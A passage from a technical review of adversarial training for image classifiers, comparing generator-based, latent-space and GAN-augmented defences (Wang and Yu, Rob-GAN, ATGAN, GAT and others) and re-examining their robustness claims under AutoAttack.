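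Joint training of this kind can go round in circles. Suppose each network has a single parameter and the loss is θφ. The classifier wants to lower it and the generator wants to raise it, and the only stable point is θ = φ = 0. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time,

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\phi, \qquad \phi' = \phi + \eta\theta, \qquad \theta'^2 + \phi'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(\theta^2 + \phi^2).$$

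The pair circles the solution and slowly moves away from it. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in a hundred steps. In a real defence, the equivalent would be a classifier that loses its resistance to an old attack as it learns to resist the current one.

Wang and Yu reduce this by adding (γ/2)‖∇_φ F‖² to the classifier's objective, where F is the whole game's objective. In the toy game, the extra term is (γ/2)θ². It pulls θ towards zero, so θ and φ spiral inwards if the steps are small enough.

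The classifier tended to overpower the generator, which then looked as if it couldn't improve, although more training would have made it stronger. The generator therefore took five gradient steps on each batch, and on MNIST it repeated this five times for every classifier update.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the classifier trained against the generator kept 94.7% accuracy under white-box FGSM and 87.1% under ten-step PGD. A classifier of the same design trained on PGD kept 95.5% and 92.9%, and an undefended one fell to zero under PGD. Training against the generator therefore protected the classifier from PGD without using PGD in training, but less well than training on PGD did.

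On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the generator-trained network's accuracy fell from 91.5% under FGSM to 38.0% under PGD at ε = 0.05. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look very robust.

Wang and Yu present the method mainly as protection against black-box attacks. On MNIST, it did about as well as PGD training against images transferred from other networks. On CIFAR-10, it had higher clean accuracy than PGD training and did better against every transferred attack except PGD images made on a second network trained in the same way. Against those, its accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 73.1% for the PGD-trained network. Transferred attacks were usually most effective between networks that shared a training method, and an attacker might well guess that method.

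### Why a generator falls behind a search

PGD looks for a perturbation separately for every image. A generator has one set of parameters for all of them, and its loss can never exceed what an ideal search would reach:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\varepsilon\, G_\phi(x),\, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Training against a generator lowers the classifier's loss on the perturbations the generator produces, but robustness depends on the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, which the generator may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) doesn't find the exact worst case either, but it starts afresh on each image and uses the classifier's current gradient at every step.

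The size of the gap between a generator and PGD depends on how similar the worst perturbations are across images. For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is ε times the sign of the weights, with a plus for one class and a minus for the other. Every image has one of these two patterns as its worst perturbation, so a very simple generator would be as good as PGD. For a neural network, the worst perturbation changes from image to image.

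Wang and Yu provide a way to measure this. After training their CIFAR-10 classifiers, they froze them and trained new generators to attack them. One kind saw the whole image. Another saw only the label, so it could output just ten patterns, one for each class. The budget was 8/256, about 0.031, and these are the accuracies that remained:

| Classifier | Clean | New generator, sees image | New generator, sees label | Ten-step PGD |
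|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.6% | 6.1% | 11.2% | 1.3% |
| Trained against a generator | 91.1% | 53.7% | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| Trained on PGD | 75.3% | 71.3% | 70.2% | 41.2% |

Ten fixed patterns were enough to ruin the accuracy of the undefended classifier, which means many of its weaknesses were shared by whole classes of images. After PGD training, no generator lowered accuracy by much more than five points, while PGD still lowered it by 34. The remaining weaknesses were apparently specific to individual images, and generators are worst at exploiting that kind. A generator's attacks can therefore be strong early in training but very weak later.

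In the middle row, the new image generator cut accuracy by 37 points, although it had the same design and budget as the one that trained with the classifier. So joint training hadn't found the strongest attack even among those its own generator could represent. A defender who tests only with the generator left over from training would miss this weakness.

The last column is a less reliable comparison of the two defences. The generator-trained network scores slightly higher under PGD, although the paper describes PGD training as best. With a wider network, PGD training scores clearly higher, at 60.2% compared with 49.6% for generator training.

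### Making the attacks more varied

A generator can also collapse to a few patterns. If one perturbation fools the classifier on most images, a loss that rewards only fooling doesn't push the generator to produce others. *NAG* therefore adds a loss term that rewards diversity. Its generator turns ten random numbers into a perturbation for a full-size photograph, and one version learned patterns that could fool seven networks at once. But visibly different patterns may exploit the same weakness, so diversity alone doesn't show that a classifier trained on them will resist a new attack.

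The evidence from Wang and Yu is discouraging. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against four generators: a narrow and a wide one that took the image as input, one that took only random numbers, and one that took only the label. An undefended classifier's accuracy ranged from 6.1% to 45.3% depending on which generator attacked it. The four classifiers trained against the generators were nearly the same, with 33.4% to 37.7% accuracy under PGD. The main experiment had reached 44.3% with the wide image generator, so details of the training run mattered more than the choice of generator, and Wang and Yu conclude much the same.

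*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) also generates perturbations from a random vector, without using the image. Its generator learns to maximise an optimal transport distance between attacked and clean images, the kind of distance the Wasserstein GAN uses. The classifier learns internal features that bring the two groups closer together. Each perturbation needs one pass through the generator and no gradient with respect to the image, so training takes less computation than with PGD. The paper claims robustness comparable to the best published results, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

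Some related defences keep an ordinary attack and use the second network as a critic. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (Matyasko and Chau, 2018) trains a critic to distinguish attacked images from real images of the class the attack targeted. The classifier's loss is lower when the critic can't distinguish them, so the classifier learns to change its answer only when the image really resembles the new class. *GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) trains a critic to predict from the classifier's output scores whether the input was attacked, and trains the classifier to produce scores that don't reveal this. In both cases a designer still chooses the attack, so the critic can change what the classifier learns from the attacked images but doesn't add new attacks to the training.

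### Giving the generator a gradient

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares three generators on CIFAR-10. The "naive" attacker takes only the image as input. The gradient attacker also takes the gradient of the classifier's loss. The two-step attacker applies the same network twice, computing a new gradient after the first perturbation. This resembles two steps of PGD, except that the network has learned how to use each gradient.

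They tested each classifier with PGD at a budget of 0.031, and tested two of them with the attackers from their own training. Each figure is the worst of five runs, apart from the PGD-training baseline, which comes from earlier published results:

| Training method | Clean | Its own attacker | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive attacker | 94.5% | not reported | 0.01% | not reported |
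| Gradient attacker | 85.8% | 49.7% | 51.2% | 47.7% |
| Two-step attacker | 85.4% | 52.7% | 54.3% | 52.1% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | not applicable | 47.0% | not reported |

The naive attacker gave no protection. The classifier's high clean accuracy suggests that it had barely changed in response to the attacks. This seems to contradict Wang and Yu, whose image-only generators left 33% to 44% accuracy under PGD. However, they had taken special steps to keep the generator strong. Their PGD attack was also ten steps shorter, but that is unlikely to explain such a difference. An image-only generator can evidently help, but only if its designer stops the classifier from getting too far ahead of it.

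With the gradient as an input, both learned attackers lowered accuracy more than 20-step PGD did and slightly less than 100-step PGD did. So these classifiers had not simply learned to beat a weak generator.

The learned attackers also did better than the PGD-training baseline. The comparison is fairer on CIFAR-100, where Jiang and colleagues trained the baseline themselves. Under 100-step PGD, the classifier trained with PGD kept 22.1% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for the one trained with the gradient attacker and 29.8% for the one trained with the two-step attacker. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 1,311 seconds with PGD training, 618 with the gradient attacker and 805 with the two-step attacker. PGD training took longer because it computed ten gradients for each image, while the learned attackers need only one or two.

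The successful generators receive the same gradient as PGD and work within the same ℓ∞ budget, but they have learned to use the gradient in fewer steps. This is a real improvement, but they are better described as fast optimisers than as a source of attacks nobody had imagined, which was the original hope.

In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried to generate attacks that were both strong and varied. Their generator recursively refines a perturbation over several passes and uses randomness to produce different perturbations for the same image. They reported better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under several white-box and black-box attacks.

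### AutoAttack

By 2020, claims of robustness were hard to compare because each paper used its own attacks and settings. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove this variation. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size of PGD as it runs. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget so it can explore the whole permitted region. At set points, it checks whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. If not, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

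The two versions try to raise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and can fail for a reason unrelated to robustness. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits to probabilities. If the logits are 10 for the right class and 6 and 2 for two others, the right class has a probability of about 98%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answers, but the right class's probability then rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic, so the gradient becomes zero and PGD can't move.

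The other version avoids this with the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where z_y is the logit of the right class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it equals −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100. It becomes positive only when another class wins. AutoAttack uses a slightly different formula that aims at one chosen wrong class, and tries nine such classes in turn.

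The third attack, FAB, uses a linear approximation to the boundary between classes to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes within the allowed perturbation size and keeps those that move the classifier's output scores closer to an error, using up to 5,000 queries. It needs no gradients, so it may still find adversarial examples when a defence has masked its gradients.

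Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic classifiers, using the original networks where they could get them. The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13. For the remaining classifier, it came within 0.03 percentage points of a result that had taken 180 restarts.

### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

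The 49 included both networks by Jang and colleagues and the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. They also included a network by Zhang and Xu, who developed adversarial interpolation training. That method attacks an image by moving its internal features towards those of another image, and also adjusts the training labels. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, again about 0.031, on CIFAR-10:

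| Classifier | Claimed | Best gradient-based attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Jang and colleagues | 94.6% | 93.6% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 89.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues | 37.4% | 35.0% | 44.3% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 37.5% | 66.9% | 36.5% |

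On MNIST, training against the generator had seemed to give accuracy five points higher than the PGD-trained baseline, but under AutoAttack it was half a point lower. AutoAttack, designed three years after the baseline, lowered the baseline's own accuracy by only about one point. This is good evidence for the original work of Mądry and colleagues, who had tested the baseline against attacks with many steps and restarts.

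Nearly all of the generator-trained network's fall in accuracy came from Square Attack. Gradient-based attacks left 93.6% of the images correctly classified, while Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients, left 88.0%. A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a warning sign of masked gradients. The PGD-trained baseline also has a gap, of two points, so generators aren't the only cause. But Jang's network has a gap of 5.6 points, the largest among the nine MNIST classifiers that Croce and Hein tested. A likely explanation is that the classifier had learned partly to resist attacks that follow gradients, as its generator's attacks and most of the usual tests do.

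On CIFAR-10, the generator-trained network's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, about as much as the PGD-trained network's, so the robustness claimed for it was fairly accurate. Its clean accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 87.1% for the PGD-trained network. The two networks may differ in design, so their nine-point difference under AutoAttack can't be attributed to the training method alone.

Zhang and Xu's figure for adversarial interpolation training fell by almost half under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues added their gradient attacker to the same training method and reported 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. Croce and Hein didn't test that combination, but there is good reason to doubt the figure, because the highest accuracy that AutoAttack left on any CIFAR-10 classifier at this budget was 59.5%.

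The attacks on Zhang and Xu's own network also show how much measured robustness depends on the attack's loss. Under Auto-PGD, the network's accuracy was 71.4% with cross-entropy, 49.4% with the logit ratio and 37.5% when the attack aimed the logit ratio at nine wrong classes in turn, although all three runs followed gradients within the same budget. A network trained on cross-entropy attacks could therefore look nearly twice as robust as it is if the tester also uses cross-entropy.

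Jiang and colleagues' results with ordinary PGD training are more believable because they are close to those of other good defences, but AutoAttack would probably lower them by a few points too. Their reported gain over the CIFAR-10 baseline is also only a few points, so both networks need to be tested under the same attack to check it.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, and an attacker who studies one particular defence may do better. For one MNIST network, trained so that its robustness could be proved, they report that accuracy at ε = 0.3 is at least 93.3% by proof and at most 94.0% under AutoAttack. The results for the generator-trained networks support only much weaker claims.

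### Attacks outside the generator's budget

AutoAttack tests a classifier with new attack algorithms but keeps the perturbation budget used in training. Most of the generators discussed here weren't built to produce other kinds of perturbation, since their designers fixed the norm in advance. Wang and Yu point out that changing the last layer of their generator would make it produce ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations instead.

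Some later work tries to widen the range of perturbations on which the classifier trains. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) observe that training on several types of perturbation at once takes much more computation, so they train a generator whose noise is meant to improve robustness to several types together. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* does not limit its changes to one predefined aspect of the image, and claims better robustness to unseen attacks. Changing the set of training perturbations is more relevant to a rotation or a blur than a faster search within ±ε.

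## Does training on a model of the data protect against new kinds of attack?

Training on a model of the data can protect against some new attacks if the classifier also trains on ordinary pixel perturbations. The best evidence comes from Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. When they added attacks on a generator's latent code to PGD training, accuracy rose by 1 to 12 percentage points under seven attacks not used in training, and fell by one point under PGD. When they trained on latent attacks alone, PGD reduced accuracy to almost zero.

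Like Defense-GAN, training on latent attacks uses a generator trained on unperturbed images, but it needs the generator only while the classifier trains. The attack changes the generator's latent code instead of the pixels. A small change to the code can alter the lighting or redraw a stroke, which a limit of ±ε on every pixel would forbid. Researchers hope that a classifier trained on such changes will also cope with changes that weren't in its training.

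### Searching for pairs of images

Jalal and Dimakis, who broke Defense-GAN with a search through latent codes, used a similar search to train classifiers. They call the method the Robust Manifold Defense. PGD starts from a training image and perturbs it, whereas their attack chooses both images itself. It looks for two codes, z and z′, whose images are close together but get different answers from the classifier C:

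$$\max_{z,z'} \; L\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + 2\varepsilon.$$

Training then changes the classifier so that the two answers agree, and a second loss term keeps it accurate on the labelled training images. The pairs need no labels.

Here η is the generator's reconstruction error, meaning the furthest that a real image may lie from the generator's range, and ε is the attacker's ℓ2 budget. The limit on the distance follows from the triangle inequality. Take a real image x and an attacked version x′ at most ε away. Let G(z) be the closest generated image to x, and G(z′) the closest to x′. Then G(z) is within η of x, and so within η + ε of x′. The closest generated image to x′ can't be further away than that, so G(z′) is also within η + ε of x′. Adding up the three steps from G(z) to x, to x′ and to G(z′) gives

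$$\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \;\le\; \eta + \varepsilon + (\eta + \varepsilon) \;=\; 2\eta + 2\varepsilon.$$

If the classifier gives nearly the same answer for every pair this close, it also does so for the reconstructions of x and x′. A poor generator makes this harder because it raises the distance limit. With ε = 1.5, the limit is 3 for a perfect generator and 5 for one with η = 1. Jalal and Dimakis warn that too large a limit could make the classifier "overly defensive" and less robust on real images.

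The bound covers reconstructions, but a classifier that receives x′ itself may still misclassify it. In the earlier two-pixel example, the classifier was flawed because it reacted to the difference between the pixels. Every image in the generator's range has equal pixels, so no pair of generated images could reveal that flaw. Jalal and Dimakis combine their method with PGD training, which does explore directions outside the generator's range.

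The classifier also can't give the same label to both images in every close pair. A generator is continuous, so as the code for a three gradually changes into the code for an eight, the image must cross the classifier's boundary somewhere, and two very similar images will lie on either side of it. Training can only make the classifier less confident there. The results on gender classification with CelebA fit this. Before training, 57% of the close pairs that the attack found got different labels. After training, 22% still did, but the average divergence between the classifier's two outputs had fallen from 2.47 to 0.08.

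### The Robust Manifold Defense on MNIST

For MNIST, Jalal and Dimakis started from a classifier already trained with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They searched for 50 pairs, took one small gradient step to make the classifier agree on them, ran five more passes of PGD training, and repeated the cycle about ten times. The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, so these results don't involve a GAN.

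They compared the result with PGD training alone and with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for a clean image and its attacked version:

| White-box attack on MNIST | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps, ℓ2 budget 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| PGD, 100 steps, ℓ2 budget 1.5 | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
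| PGD, 40 steps, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| PGD, 100 steps, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

All three classifiers had trained at a budget of 1.5, so the larger budget was unseen. When the budget rose by two thirds, PGD training lost about 14 points and TRADES about 22, but the Robust Manifold Defense lost only one. Such a small drop is surprising and could be a sign of masked gradients. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 doesn't show whether the gradients are masked, since both runs follow the same ones.

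The figures in the table all come from the designers' own PGD tests. Lin and colleagues cite the MNIST result but did not retest that classifier. A search without gradients, such as Square Attack, would be a better test than PGD.

It is also unclear how much the generated pairs contributed. The ten cycles used only about 500 pairs and ten gradient steps, compared with some 50 further passes of PGD training. Jalal and Dimakis suggest that the pairs push the classifier out of one solution so that PGD training can settle into a better one. If so, a random push of the same size might have worked too. With more pairs, the classifier overfitted to flaws in the generated images, and its accuracy could fall to chance.

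### Using generated images as extra training data

Jalal and Dimakis noticed that PGD training could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images while accuracy on the test images stayed near 90%. Liu and Hsieh, in *Rob-GAN* (2019), studied the same gap on CIFAR-10 by measuring how steeply the loss changes around each image. During PGD training, the slope stayed low around training images but kept growing around test images, so the classifier had mostly become robust near the images it had trained on.

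Their remedy is to train on more images. In Rob-GAN, the generator makes an image from a random code and a class label. The discriminator judges whether each image is real and also predicts its class. PGD perturbs the real images before the discriminator sees them. After this joint training, Liu and Hsieh fine-tune the part that predicts the class on attacked versions of both real and generated images:

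$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The generator therefore supplies new starting images, while PGD still supplies the perturbations. Liu and Hsieh tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on 143 classes of ImageNet, with pixel values running from −1 to 1, so each budget is twice what it would be on the usual scale:

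| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | PGD training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.08 | 23.6% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet subset, clean | 20.1% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet subset, 0.01 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| ImageNet subset, 0.03 | 8.3% | 13.7% |

On CIFAR-10, Rob-GAN improved accuracy under attack with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. On the ImageNet subset, the biggest gain was on clean images. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, both classifiers kept about 42% of their clean accuracy, so the generated images seem to have made the classifier more accurate without making its correct answers harder for an attack to change. Liu and Hsieh did not test Rob-GAN on a kind of attack left out of training, although they expected other gradient attacks to give the same results.

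*Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) introduces ATGAN. Like APE-GAN's, its generator takes an attacked image and outputs a cleaned one, and it stays in place after training. The discriminator also acts as the classifier. During training, PGD attacks the generator and classifier together, so ATGAN trains against the kind of attack that defeated APE-GAN. An extra loss term compares the features of the cleaned image and the unattacked original instead of their pixels, which lets the generator's output differ somewhat from the original. Wang and colleagues count these outputs as extra training data.

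They use "generalisation" mainly for performance at other ℓ∞ budgets. These are their MNIST results for networks that trained at ε = 0.3:

| Test budget | PGD-trained network | ATGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85.7% | 98.3% |
| 0.30 | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.45 | 5.0% | 95.2% |

The middle column can't be an accurate measure of robustness. Every perturbation within 0.15 is also within 0.30, so true accuracy at 0.30 can be at most 85.7%. The attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 14% of the images. A likely cause is the PGD step size, which the paper gives as 1 for MNIST. That is more than three times the 0.30 limit, so each step moves pixels to the edge of the permitted range and smaller changes are never tested. A network could learn to recognise those extreme changes and still fail on milder ones.

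The ATGAN figures come from the same attack, so they are weak evidence too. Wang and colleagues did check for masked gradients. Accuracy on MNIST stayed at 97.0% under 1,000 attack steps and fell to 0.5% when they removed the limit on the perturbation. The second result is reassuring, but the extra steps would add little to the attack if each one was still too large.

On SVHN, where the step size was more reasonable, ATGAN kept 68.0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 64.2% against a 1,000-step attack. The PGD-trained baseline kept 57.9% against only seven steps, so the gain looks real there. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. ATGAN beat the baseline at every test budget when both networks trained at 2/255, but lost at every budget when both trained at 8/255. Strangely, ATGAN was more robust at 8/255 after training at 2/255 (67.8%) than after training at 6/255 (59.2%). The 67.8% is also higher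 than the accuracy of any CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack, so it would probably fall under a stronger attack.

### Attacks inside and outside the range

Whether latent attacks can replace pixel attacks in training depends on where ordinary adversarial examples lie. To find out, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset of the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, rotated, sheared and resized. Because they wrote the program that draws the letters, they knew exactly which images belonged to the data and didn't need a trained generator to approximate them.

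They attacked these images with PGD and looked for the closest valid image to each result. It was almost always the original, so the perturbations pointed almost straight out of the set of valid images. This supports part of the reasoning behind Defense-GAN, at least for attacks that ignore the projection. But the search kept the correct letter and typeface fixed and varied only the position and shape, which made it easier to recover the original than it would be for a real defence, which doesn't know the correct letter.

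Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples among the valid images by changing the latent code:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(f(G(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3.$$

For real datasets, each class had its own generator, so that an attacked eight should still be an eight. This addresses the objection that Morlock and Wang later raised about latent attacks on Defense-GAN, but only to the extent that each generator has learned its class correctly. The attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten eight, and were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

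Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. More data lowered both the error rate on clean images and the success rate of the latent attack, but barely changed the success rate of ordinary PGD. They conclude that an adversarial example inside the range is an ordinary mistake on a plausible image, and that robustness to pixel perturbations is a largely separate property.

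Their training results fit this account. Training on latent attacks improved accuracy on clean images, especially when few were available. The benefit shrank on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate. Latent training gave little protection from ordinary PGD, and combining it with PGD training raised clean accuracy but somewhat reduced robustness. A defender who wants protection from both latent attacks and PGD therefore has to train on both.

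### Training on both kinds

Lin and colleagues did this with more complicated images. They took about 77,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes and used most of them to train StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed and varied pictures. They then replaced every photograph with its closest match among the images StyleGAN can generate. The generator can therefore reproduce every image in the new dataset exactly, which removes reconstruction error from the experiment.

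Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds two attacks together:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\, G(w_i)+\delta,\, y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \kappa} L\big(\theta,\, G(w_i+\lambda),\, y_i\big) \Big\}.$$

The first attack changes the pixels of the image G(w_i) by at most ε = 4/255. The second changes its latent code w_i by at most κ = 0.02. Both use five PGD steps in training.

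For unseen attacks they turned to the test suite by Kang and colleagues. Its fog and snow attacks add artificial weather, the elastic attack bends the picture, and the Gabor attack adds patterns of fine stripes. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that a JPEG file stores instead of the pixels. In each case the attacker adjusts the change to fool the classifier, so the fog is chosen fog and not random mist. Lin and colleagues also used the suite's ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but left out its most extreme strengths. The last two columns show results for the same classifiers on the original photographs:

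| Attack | PGD training | Latent training | Both | PGD training, original photos | Both, original photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 78.1% | 78.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 38.9% | 0.3% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 34.6% |
| Latent code, 50 steps | 7.2% | 27.5% | 20.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Fog (unseen) | 19.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Snow (unseen) | 46.4% | 28.4% | 51.2% | 45.9% | 50.6% |
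| Elastic (unseen) | 50.3% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 46.7% | 54.1% |
| Gabor (unseen) | 50.4% | 5.2% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| JPEG (unseen) | 10.2% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| ℓ2 (unseen) | 42.0% | 5.9% | 51.4% | 39.7% | 48.4% |
| ℓ1 (unseen) | 21.2% | 14.7% | 29.7% | unclear | unclear |

(The paper prints the same ℓ1 figures for both sets of images, to two decimal places, for all the adversarially trained classifiers. This is probably a copying error.)

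Training on both kinds of attack beat PGD training under all seven unseen attacks on the generated images. But it also made the classifier 4.7 points more accurate on clean images, and the gains under snow, elastic and Gabor attacks were about that size or smaller. The gains under fog, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks were larger, at 8 to 12 points, so better clean accuracy doesn't explain them.

Latent training seems to help most directly with changes like those the generator can make. On its own, it did slightly better than PGD training under fog, which changes the whole picture smoothly, and very badly under Gabor noise, which adds fine texture. But this can't be the full explanation, because adding latent training to PGD training improved accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by nine points, even though latent training alone gave almost no protection from them. Lin and colleagues suggest that latent attacks steer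 the classifier towards more meaningful features of the image.

None of the classifiers in the comparison trained on random changes to the latent code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes had to be adversarial. Stutz and colleagues had found that adversarially chosen shifts and rotations improved clean accuracy more than random ones did.

Accuracy under ordinary attacks fell slightly. On the generated images, it fell by one point under PGD and by two points when an image counted as correct only if FGSM, PGD and a third gradient attack all failed. On the original photographs, it fell by nearly three points. Lin and colleagues also added latent attacks to TRADES, which raised accuracy under fog from 18.1% to 30.6% and under JPEG from 14.1% to 23.6%, but lowered it by a point under snow and Gabor attacks and by 3.5 points under PGD.

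The training improved the classifier's protection against new attacks, but the classifier is still not well protected. It correctly classified fewer than a third of the generated images under fog and only one in seven under the JPEG attack.

### Changing style and detail

*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* reports good results without training on pixel attacks. Its method, Generative Adversarial Training (GAT), differs from the similarly named Generative Adversarial Trainer of Lee and colleagues in using a fixed StyleGAN. An attacker can change StyleGAN's style variables, which control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and its noise variables, which control fine detail.

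GAT generates an image with StyleGAN, then changes the variables that control the image by gradient steps until the classifier makes a mistake. It changes different groups of StyleGAN's layers separately, since early layers affect the layout of a scene and late ones its colours and textures. It discards any image that needs more than ten steps, because long searches tend to produce unrealistic pictures. The classifier trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

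No norm limits these changes, so someone has to check that they leave the label intact. In the paper, three people labelled each of 4,800 attacked images. The majority agreed with the original label for 98.7% of the style attacks and 99.7% of the noise attacks.

The attacks also show that a guarantee for one norm does not ensure robustness to other changes. Randomised smoothing is a defence that is provably robust to small ℓ2 perturbations. A classifier that used it had 63.1% accuracy on clean images, 37.8% under noise attacks and 21.7% under style attacks. These results don't contradict the proof, because the attacks use perturbations it doesn't cover.

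The main comparison uses LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes in ten classes. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, the recolouring attack changes colours across the image, and the perceptual attack limits a distance meant to match human judgement, calculated from a neural network's internal features. In perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2020, the classifier trains on attacks limited by such a distance. The bold figures mark attacks that the classifier had trained on:

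| Training method | Clean | GAT's attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5% | **78.4%** | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | **56.7%** | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | **66.0%** | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | **60.7%** | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | **30.1%** |

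Training on one narrow kind of change gave good protection against that kind but usually very little against others. GAT and perceptual training both did much better on unseen attacks. On the three attacks that neither method used in training (PGD, spatial and recolouring), GAT averaged 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%, mostly because of recolouring. GAT had a clearer advantage on clean images, where it scored 17 points higher than perceptual training and slightly above an ordinary classifier's 88.9%.

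These figures for perceptual training come from the designers of a competing method, who may have tuned their own method more carefully. Both methods also scored about 17 points lower than PGD training against PGD attacks. Lin and colleagues kept this loss much smaller by including pixel attacks in their training.

GAT's 39.4% accuracy under PGD is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Lin and colleagues found that training on latent attacks alone gave only 0.3% accuracy under PGD, and Stutz and colleagues also found little benefit. GAT may do better because it also attacks StyleGAN's noise variables. These change fine detail across the image, which is closer to a pixel perturbation than anything Lin and colleagues could produce by changing the style code. Or its PGD test may have been weaker. Running AutoAttack on both classifiers at the same budget would help decide between these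 explanations.

### Learning the perturbations from examples

The methods that train on latent attacks use a generator of clean images to determine which changes the classifier is trained on. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) instead learns the changes from pairs of clean and altered images. This is useful for changes such as lighting, which are easy to photograph but hard to define with a formula.

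The method uses a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives the clean image x as well as a latent code z. The code describes how to alter the image, and the set of allowed perturbations becomes

$$S(x) = \{\, G(x, z) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A defender can then run ordinary adversarial training, with the attacker searching over z. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a set built this way meets several conditions for fitting the data, such as containing close approximations of the altered images. It applies the method to common image corruptions and changes in lighting, and uses the learned sets to certify robustness.

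Such a certificate covers only the learned set, so it doesn't apply to a real change in lighting that the decoder can't reproduce. The method makes it possible to train against changes that no norm describes well, but the defender has to collect examples of each kind of change beforehand, and there is no particular reason to expect protection from a kind that is missing from the examples.

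## What do these defences assume, and why do they look best on MNIST?

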